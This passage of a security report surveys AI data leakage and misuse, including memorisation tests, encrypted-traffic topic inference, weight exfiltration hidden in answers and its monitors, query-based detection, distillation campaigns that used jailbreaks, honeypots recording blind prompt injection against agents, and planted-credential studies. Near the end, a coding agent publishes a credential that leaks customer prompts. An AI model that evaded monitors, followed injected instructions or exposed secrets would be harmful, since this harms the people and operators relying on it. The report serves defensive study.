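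Changing one word changes the code of every run that contains it. If every tenth word of a passage differs, no ten-word run matches, and the filter finds nothing even though 90% of the words are the same. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still produced memorised text in slightly different form. Usually this took a small change to the request, but sometimes the original request was enough, so near copies can get past a filter even when nobody is trying to evade it.

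Later work has loosened the match. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, needed to recognise long passages that a model had reproduced with small errors. Their method finds all the exact matches between a book and a model's output, joins those separated by at most two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Suppose two matching passages of 60 words stand five words apart. The first step leaves them separate, the second joins them, and the method counts 120 words, leaving out the five that differ. The score is

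near-verbatim recall = matched words / words in the book

Ahmed and colleagues used this to measure copying after generation, when they already knew which book to compare the output with. A live filter would have to search every protected document before the user sees the answer. It would also flag more legitimate text, since standard contract clauses and quotations recur with small changes in thousands of business documents. It would still miss a summary that reveals a report's conclusions in new words.

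### Judging whether a disclosure suits its setting

Suppose the mail assistant writes that an employee has diabetes. This may be proper in a message to the company doctor, but it is a leak in a message to a supplier. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, for example in confidence. A detector built on this idea gives a language model these facts along with the text and has it judge whether the disclosure is appropriate.

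Existing detectors differ in what they flag. OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for private phone numbers and ignores those of organisations. Cisco's detector flags both and leaves the hardest part, deciding which numbers are sensitive, to a later component. Hsu and Berlin argue that this approach is easier to adapt to different uses.

Some measurements bear on part of that question. In *REDACT*, GPT-4.1 found 74% of highly sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, compared with 7% for Presidio, so language models are much better at finding the material that needs judgement. Rating how sensitive an item is proved harder. Agreement on the ratings was 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.25:

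kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 87% of the time, presumably because most items belong in the same tier. When three language models scored the quality of the benchmark's data, all three gave the sensitivity ratings their lowest or near-lowest marks. Even a perfect sensitivity rating does not determine who may receive the information, so these figures don't measure how often a judge gets the context wrong. To measure that, an operator would need to test the judge on pairs of cases in which only the recipient or the purpose changes.

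### Measuring memorisation with canaries

A scanner sees only what a model happens to write. Developers can test what a model has memorised by planting canaries in its training data, a different use from planting fake credentials in a live service. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the method. They wrote a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, filled the gap at random, and added the sentence to the training data. After training, they calculated how probable the model found the sentence with every possible number in the gap, and sorted the numbers from most to least probable. The true number's place in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

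exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. At rank 1, the second term, log₂ of the rank, is zero, so the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the second term is about 10, which leaves 19.9 bits. If the model had learned nothing about the number, the number's rank would be random and its exposure would be below 1 bit half the time. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need when working down the ranked list.

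In the experiment, the model ranked the planted number first out of a billion candidates and assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed in one digit. Yet an ordinary user would probably not have seen the number, because it began with 2 and the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit. Exposure can therefore reveal memorisation that a scan of ordinary answers misses.

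Sorting a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure from a random sample. A sample of 1,000 can't measure exposure much above 10 bits, because the model may give the true secret a higher probability than every number in the sample. For higher values, they fit a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolate.

They applied the test to Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no sign of memorising canaries that appeared very rarely in its billions of training sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, too low for their extraction methods to recover it. But a much smaller translation model fully memorised a canary inserted four times. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, so a company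 that trains a model on its own records needs to run the test itself.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to models that have been trained further, to detect slight memorisation that does not appear in their answers. The test requires control of the training data and access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents a finished model usually lacks. It also measures only how exposed the planted secrets are. Real secrets may be more or less exposed, depending on how often they occur and how unusual they are.

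### Training data recovered from released models

Researchers without that access can only try to make a model repeat its training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered word-for-word training text from an early version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection resembling the likely training data.

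Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four newer commercial models in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models produced the text only after a jailbreak, while Gemini and Grok produced it without one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of which are still under copyright.

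Most attempts recovered far less, usually no more than 10% of a book. The team had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised, and reported the best run for each model and book. It also used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies. They do show that safeguards in commercial products had not removed the problem. When the team tried again in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, the method still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was by then no longer available in Anthropic's app, and all four models are older than the ones these companies now promote, so the percentages may not hold for current products.

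A famous novel is also an easy case, since copies and quotations of it appear across the internet. The canary experiments suggest that a model is much less likely to memorise a customer record it has seen once, though a record repeated in many backups or email threads is more like the novel.

### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of an answer but hardly changes their length. For the methods that web services normally use,

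size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

A chatbot that sends its answer a few tokens at a time reveals the size of each piece and the pauses between them. The Whisper Leak attack uses this sequence to infer topics. To test it, McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to each model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the recorded traffic. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in new wording.

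McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% when the attack caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The researchers warn that these figures are extrapolations, and the test was too small to establish them. If the attack catches 20% of its targets, even 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of no more than one in 50,000, and the study had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions.

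The study evaluated three remedies a provider can use: adding random-length padding to each piece of the answer, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy packets, which doubles or triples the traffic. On the models highlighted in the study, where the remedies helped least, each remedy lowered the area under the precision–recall curve by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Sending tokens in batches of five worked much better on most of the other models tested.

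OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding, and McDonald and Bar Or describe Mistral's fix as similar in effect. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service no longer practical, although padding lowered the attack's score on one Azure model only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The base rate helps explain Microsoft's view. Without padding, a different classifier scored 93.4% on the same model, but with one target in 10,000, its projected precision was 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the targets. Its projected precision was still 100% when it caught only the easiest 5%, however, so the score alone doesn't prove that the service is safe.

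The Whisper Leak results all predate the fixes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) provides newer figures for cloud services. Its classifiers, using only encrypted traffic, identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of the prompt with 76.7%. They also identified the task of a group of cooperating agents with up to 90.7% accuracy, so the timing and size of agents' traffic leak information too. A broad category reveals less than a specific sensitive topic. These percentages also come from a benchmark, where each category is far more common than a given topic would be in real traffic.

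### Model weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the server running a model could smuggle the model's weights out in its answers. Several words would fit at many points in a sentence, and the intruder can encode data in the choice between them. The text still reads normally, so a scanner finds nothing. Copying a model by training another on its answers is a different attack that doesn't require access to the server.

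*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting model weights hidden in outputs by running the model again. A model chooses tokens at random, but a number called a seed determines the randomness, so the choices can be repeated. In one common method, the seed fixes a random offset for each possible token. The software adds each offset to the model's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. The operator logs each request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats the calculation for a random sample of the log and checks that the tokens match. This takes less computing than writing the answers, because the server can process a finished answer in a single pass.

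Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change the winner. The verifier therefore accepts a small set of plausible tokens at each position, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden must choose from that set. The most the intruder can send is

hidden bits = sum over all tokens of log₂(number of acceptable choices)

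The term is zero where only one token is acceptable. In the experiments, rounding could change about 2% of tokens. If each of these had two acceptable values, a 500-token answer could carry about ten hidden bits.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that verification leaves an intruder less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal on a busy service. The guarantee assumes that the intruder can't tamper with the logs or the trusted server, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get data out, such as through the timing of the answers.

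Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show why this matters. On four open-weight models, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless. Their test looks at how close the tie was, since rounding rarely explains a mismatch between tokens with very different totals. After each answer, it multiplies a running measure of evidence by

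1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the test reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If one harmless answer in ten looks suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so harmless traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average. The full test averages seven such measures, each with a different limit for what counts as a close tie, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if later traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate q.

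In simulated sequences of 250 answers, the test raised no false alarms. It caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties, but was much harder to catch. The test caught all such attempts on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 rule, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, flagged at least 98% of the harmless sequences and missed every intruder who didn't know the seed. They had not prescribed that setting, so the comparison covers only one way of using their rule.

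Both teams tested open-weight models rather than a company's live service, and the simulated sequences reused a limited set of recorded answers. At the remaining leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, the length of a few long answers.

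## Field observation of query patterns and real attack traffic

Combining weak evidence from many answers, as the test for hidden model weights does, can also expose misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which the company advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them. The developer's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it.

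### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Detectors that look for patterns across queries were first developed for image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can send it an image, note the result, change the image slightly and repeat until the classifier makes the desired mistake. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 examined each image separately. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that most such detectors were designed to stop attackers with full access to the model and can't recognise the intermediate images. But those images are nearly identical, and ordinary users seldom send long runs of near-copies, so such a run suggests an attack.

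Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the near-copies. Their detector is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries. A small neural network turns each incoming image into a list of numbers, which serves as a fingerprint. Comparing the raw pixels would be less reliable, because a slight shift or rotation changes so many of them. The detector then finds the k stored fingerprints closest to the new one and averages their distances:

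d = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) / k

The detector raises an alarm if d, the average distance from a query to its k nearest neighbours, is below a threshold. The operator can then reject the query or ban the account. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1. A query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its nearest neighbours has an average of 0.3 and raises an alarm, while one at distances of 4, 5 and 9 has an average of 6 and passes. A user who uploads the same photo twice also passes, because only one of the three neighbours is close.

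This method easily detected the best attacks of the time, but it required a lot of computation. *Blacklight* (2020) notes that Chen and colleagues had used it only on small image collections, and that their detector cleared its history after every alarm to save computation. The history then had to fill up again before the next alarm, so the detector flagged only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack.

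Blacklight uses hashes instead of a neural network. It rounds pixel values to coarse steps, which often removes small changes, and hashes the result. Software can then find near-copies by looking up shared hashes in an index, as it does with fingerprints of confidential documents. This takes much less computation than measuring the distance to every stored query. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences like Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

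Those attacks had not been adapted to the defence. Chen and colleagues had already described a general strategy for disguising related queries from their own detector. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), later attackers learned to control the size and direction of each change so that the similarity between queries stays just within the permitted limit. Harmless queries can also be very similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills that show the same corridor thousands of times. A stricter limit would stop more of the careful attackers, but it would also block more harmless queries like these.

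The same paper describes a detector that counts each account's ambiguous queries instead of relying on similarity. An attacker trying to change a classifier's answer has to approach the boundary between two answers, where the classifier gives both nearly the same probability, such as 49% for a cat and 48% for a dog. Ordinary photos are sometimes ambiguous too, so the detector flags only accounts that send many such queries. An attacker can keep each account's count low by spreading the queries across more accounts.

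### Detecting model copying from the spread of queries

*PRADA* (2018) uses the distances between a user's queries to detect attempts to copy an image classifier. It assumes that the distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The copying attacks of the time started from a few natural images and generated artificial variations of them, which produced an unnatural mixture of distances. PRADA measures the fit to a bell curve with a standard statistic, the Shapiro–Wilk score:

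W = (a_1·x_(1) + … + a_n·x_(n))² / ((x_1 − x̄)² + … + (x_n − x̄)²)

Here x_(1) to x_(n) are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their average, and a_1 to a_n are fixed weights calculated from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances form a bell curve and lower when they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a set limit.

A copier can hide by adding dummy queries that fill the gaps in the curve. The PRADA study estimated that this takes at least 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one, depending on the model and the attack. In one test on a traffic-sign classifier, hiding 6,680 useful queries took 41,160 dummies. The detector therefore makes copying more expensive even when it raises no alarm, which may deter someone with little money.

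Newer attacks avoid even that drawback. They can query the model with natural images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing to copy a classifier of handwritten digits. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA is insensitive to such queries because the distances between them are similar to those between ordinary queries. A test for unnatural queries won't work against an attacker who has a large supply of natural images.

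### Distillation campaigns that operators reported in 2026

Large language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as programming and tool use. Anthropic also found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Metadata from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

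Repetition alone is weak evidence of distillation, since an insurance company that runs one prompt over 50,000 claims also produces highly repetitive traffic. The evidence is stronger when supposedly unrelated accounts share a payment card and send the same prompts in turn. But those accounts may also carry other traffic. One commercial proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

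Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy that reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning. Google attributed such attacks to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that Google's quarterly account of threats to its own products presents the company as "the victim and the hero".

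In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of, in a letter seen by Reuters and described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If every account was active throughout, each sent about 26 requests a day on average, no more than a busy office worker might send, so a limit on each account's usage would have missed them.

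By September, Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. It published totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
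| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. For example, DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the total in the June letter, so the two can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is up to about 860 per account, which is much easier to notice than 26.

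The totals also combine different activities. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to obtain Claude's reasoning, but it also used Claude for its own AI research. Most of Zhipu's requests over one ten-day period were for cleaning up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Forwarded requests are hard to detect by content because they come from people doing ordinary work. PRADA similarly fails to detect attacks that use natural images.

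The forwarding itself leaked customers' data to an American company they had not chosen. Anthropic found that customers who thought they were using a Chinese model had sent company credentials, internal documents and surveillance data. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

### What happened when operators responded

Banning accounts had limited effect. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting against all of them at once. It also requires some users to verify their identity and has changed Claude to summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

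Some of the companies behaved like the adaptive attackers in laboratory tests. One ran more than 12,000 trial requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable after the model's safeguards interfered with attempts to copy its cyber skills. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

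An operator can also answer suspicious requests with less useful text. Google says some of its defences can reduce the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. But *D-ADD* found that changing a classifier's reported probabilities while leaving its top answer intact gives almost no protection against someone who copies the model using only its top answers. False alarms are harder to notice than with a ban, because an honest customer may not know that the answers have got worse.

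Companies that resell access also create work for other defenders. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, investigated cases in which criminals stole a company's access keys and used them in a resale service within minutes. The victims faced nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped the theft. Unit 42 recommends spending limits with alerts for sudden changes in usage. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this purpose, but a company can monitor its bill without them.

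### Attribution, replies and shared signals

The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and described distillation as a common industry technique. Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic agrees that distillation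 is common, so the dispute is over whether these companies did it covertly, through fraudulent accounts.

Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, because the evidence is Anthropic's account records. A burst of identical prompts from linked accounts is good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but identifying the customer behind a proxy takes further steps. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, Anthropic found a single account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. An account's history may therefore mix several people's requests and contain only some of each person's.

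US agencies have made similar accusations. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. This may not be independent confirmation, since AI companies and the government exchange information about these campaigns. Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

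The agencies advise AI companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because the campaigns spread requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Each provider may therefore see too little of a campaign's traffic to notice anything unusual.

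Some information sharing already happens. In February, Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House promised in an April memo to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made accusations similar to Anthropic's.

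The published totals don't show how well this detection works. Anthropic's figures grew more than tenfold between February and September, which could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. Nobody outside knows the true total of Alibaba's traffic, so the 151 million exchanges attributed to it might be nearly all of that traffic or a small part. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many honest customers lost their accounts or had to prove their identity.

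### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so almost everything that reaches it is suspicious. This largely removes the base-rate problem that makes attacks hard to find in ordinary traffic.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports what the cloud security company observed on decoys running popular AI software. The software included the LiteLLM gateway and tools for building agents, storing documents and running models. Wiz describes three types of attack.

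Some attackers exploited flaws in connections based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools. One flaw let them in without a valid password. Another let them run their own programs, and they used this second flaw to install software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

Others used what Wiz calls blind prompt injection. They sent instructions meant to make an agent run a command that contacts a server the attacker controls. The attacker learns from this contact that the command worked, even if the agent's answer reveals nothing. A detector that reads only answers could miss this, while one that monitors tool calls or network connections might catch it. Wiz recorded the resulting activity but not the prompts, and its published example is a reconstruction. The study therefore can't show whether an input detector would have recognised the originals.

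Attackers also adapted to AI software once they were inside. On LiteLLM servers, they took the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary search for password files would not find it. They also checked which model the gateway was connected to, which would help them decide whether to steal its keys or use the model at the owner's expense. One attacker hid a mining program in a folder named after Claude's programming tool. Wiz sells software that raises an alarm whenever an AI server starts a command shell, and it recommends such an alarm because it catches an intrusion however the attacker got in.

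Wiz gives no totals for requests, attackers or successful intrusions, so its study shows which types of attack occur but not how often. Decoys on the open internet also attract mainly attackers who search for exposed servers, so they reveal little about those who email a particular company's assistant or plant instructions on a web page for agents to find. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents. That doesn't establish how many web pages contain planted instructions or what share of those instructions are malicious. Measuring this would require checking a known sample of pages and judging the purpose of each instruction, since some may be jokes or researchers' tests.

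*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a smaller honeypot study by hrbrmstr, describes three decoy servers with files that appeared to contain cloud credentials. The credentials were canaries that permitted almost nothing and triggered an alert when anyone used them. Visitors took 52 sets in six days. On August 29, 2026, one machine took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone tried to use them to run the cheapest text model in Amazon's own Nova range. All 19 attempts failed. Nightly checks for stolen keys would have caught the theft hours too late.

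The thieves also tried to disguise their query pattern. In each run, their software identified itself by between 43 and 473 different names, many belonging to AI companies' web crawlers, so that one visitor would look like many. This would fool a detector that groups requests by name, but the crawlers' operators publish ways to verify the real ones, often by network address. The author couldn't tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools. In the last theft, the canary raised an alert about a machine that never appeared in the decoys' logs.

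## A field test with planted credentials in two million prompts

A decoy server detects only the thieves who find it. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos instead put decoy credentials in nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the credentials. Moore (2026) published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

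The study concerns inference providers, companies that run models for others. Many customers reach them through a router such as OpenRouter, which Rašić (2026) calls a middleman in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*. OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. When a customer asks for a model, OpenRouter passes the request to a provider that hosts it, chosen by, for example, price or speed. That provider may pass the request on again, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt and the answer.

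### How a canary credential works

Dragos's canaries, like the fake cloud credentials in hrbrmstr's honeypots, were bait that recorded any use. Each was a working key to an empty account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform.

Each key appeared in only one prompt, so if someone logged in with a key, the researchers would know that somebody had read that prompt, and they could look up the request's provider, model, time and privacy settings. As with a honeypot, false alarms are rare. The test requires only an ordinary customer account, whereas canaries that measure memorisation require access to a model's training data.

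The prompts also contained unique web links, server names and passwords. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because software opens links for many harmless reasons, such as checking them for malware. Security software might also test whether a key is live, but someone who logs in and tries to create new users is almost certainly an intruder.

### Intruders at three providers

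Dragos found attackers stealing data from at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

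The attackers tested some of those keys within hours, and the keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. According to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), a German account of the study, the attackers listed stored files, searched for more credentials, created users and tried to switch on AI models. On November 1 the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing how well systems resist attack. Dragos published two names the tool uses to identify itself, so other defenders can search their logs for them.

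The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it entered the service. A detector that checks prompts for attacks would have had nothing to flag, because the prompts were not attacks. An activation probe or an output filter would not have run on the rejected requests.

Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them alongside the test prompts. This inference is strong because an attacker who takes every test prompt in a given period is probably copying everything. Choosing requests by their content would have missed some test prompts.

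### Resellers who read their logs

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Individual sellers offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. Dragos traced some of these sellers to home internet connections. The sellers opened the secret links in a browser and tried to log in to the researchers' servers by typing in the passwords by hand.

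Customers could reach this marketplace without choosing it, because another router secretly sent part of its traffic there. Dragos names neither business, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that Dragos does not connect the marketplace with OpenRouter. Dragos also says that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, the same trade that Unit 42 found in its investigations. A customer looking for a low price may therefore send company data to someone already committing a crime.

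In June, before the study, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about grey-market relay services for foreign models, citing privacy breaches and illicit data trading, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). Dragos added direct evidence that some sellers read the prompts and try the passwords in them.

### Links opened after requests to MiniMax

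Dragos also reported that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They also opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", and from requests sent through American companies that resell the laboratory's models. Because this happened across different resellers, the laboratory was more likely than any one of them to be opening the links.

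Reuters reported on November 26 that the laboratory was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). OpenRouter had already emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read their MiniMax prompts and answers. 송's Korean report on that email, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026), says the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

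On November 24, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of those requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and had deleted the recorded links. It also said that the system recorded only links and network addresses, and that it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

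If MiniMax is right, a safeguard caused much of this leak. Opening a private link can be harmful in itself, because some links give access to a document without a password. The delay of several days doesn't rule out MiniMax's explanation, since a security system may check links in batches.

But an automatic scan does not easily explain everything that Dragos saw. One secret link, sent through an American provider, surfaced 24 days later in a workplace chat on ByteDance's Feishu service. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, according to The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* (2026). That looks like colleagues opening a message. After links stopped being opened automatically on October 22, the researchers also saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in MiniMax prompts. The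 News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, says MiniMax did not comment on the chat or the download attempts. The researchers saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region too, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened the links.

American companies opened links too. One large provider fetched a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has ordinary reasons to open web pages, but the delay suggests the company kept the link all that time.

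### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention, or ZDR, means a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. An OpenRouter customer can ask for ZDR on each request, and OpenRouter then uses only endpoints it has listed as eligible. An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model.

ZDR is a provider's promise not to store requests, so it offers little protection against someone who reads them while the provider is processing them. In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for ZDR.

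An incident at the provider Phala fits that description. An attacker took over a server that Phala was running without its full security measures, and could read requests as the server processed them, even if Phala stored none of them. The affected requests went to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8.

The promise also binds only the company that makes it. Novita, another provider, disclosed that a routing error had sent some customers' MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties might have read or stored them. Customers who chose Novita for its privacy terms could therefore have had their data handled under another company's terms. Novita did not give dates for the error.

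Rašić calls the ZDR setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and argues that the affair was not a security breach because the providers broke their own promises. This fairly describes the resellers, but Dragos found intruders at three providers, and they could have stolen data even from a company that kept its promises.

ZDR can still limit a theft from storage. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples of requests to three models for testing and kept them in a private store. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that store in a public code repository. Together's automatic scanner found the credential and the company withdrew it, but an outsider had already used it to download the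 samples.

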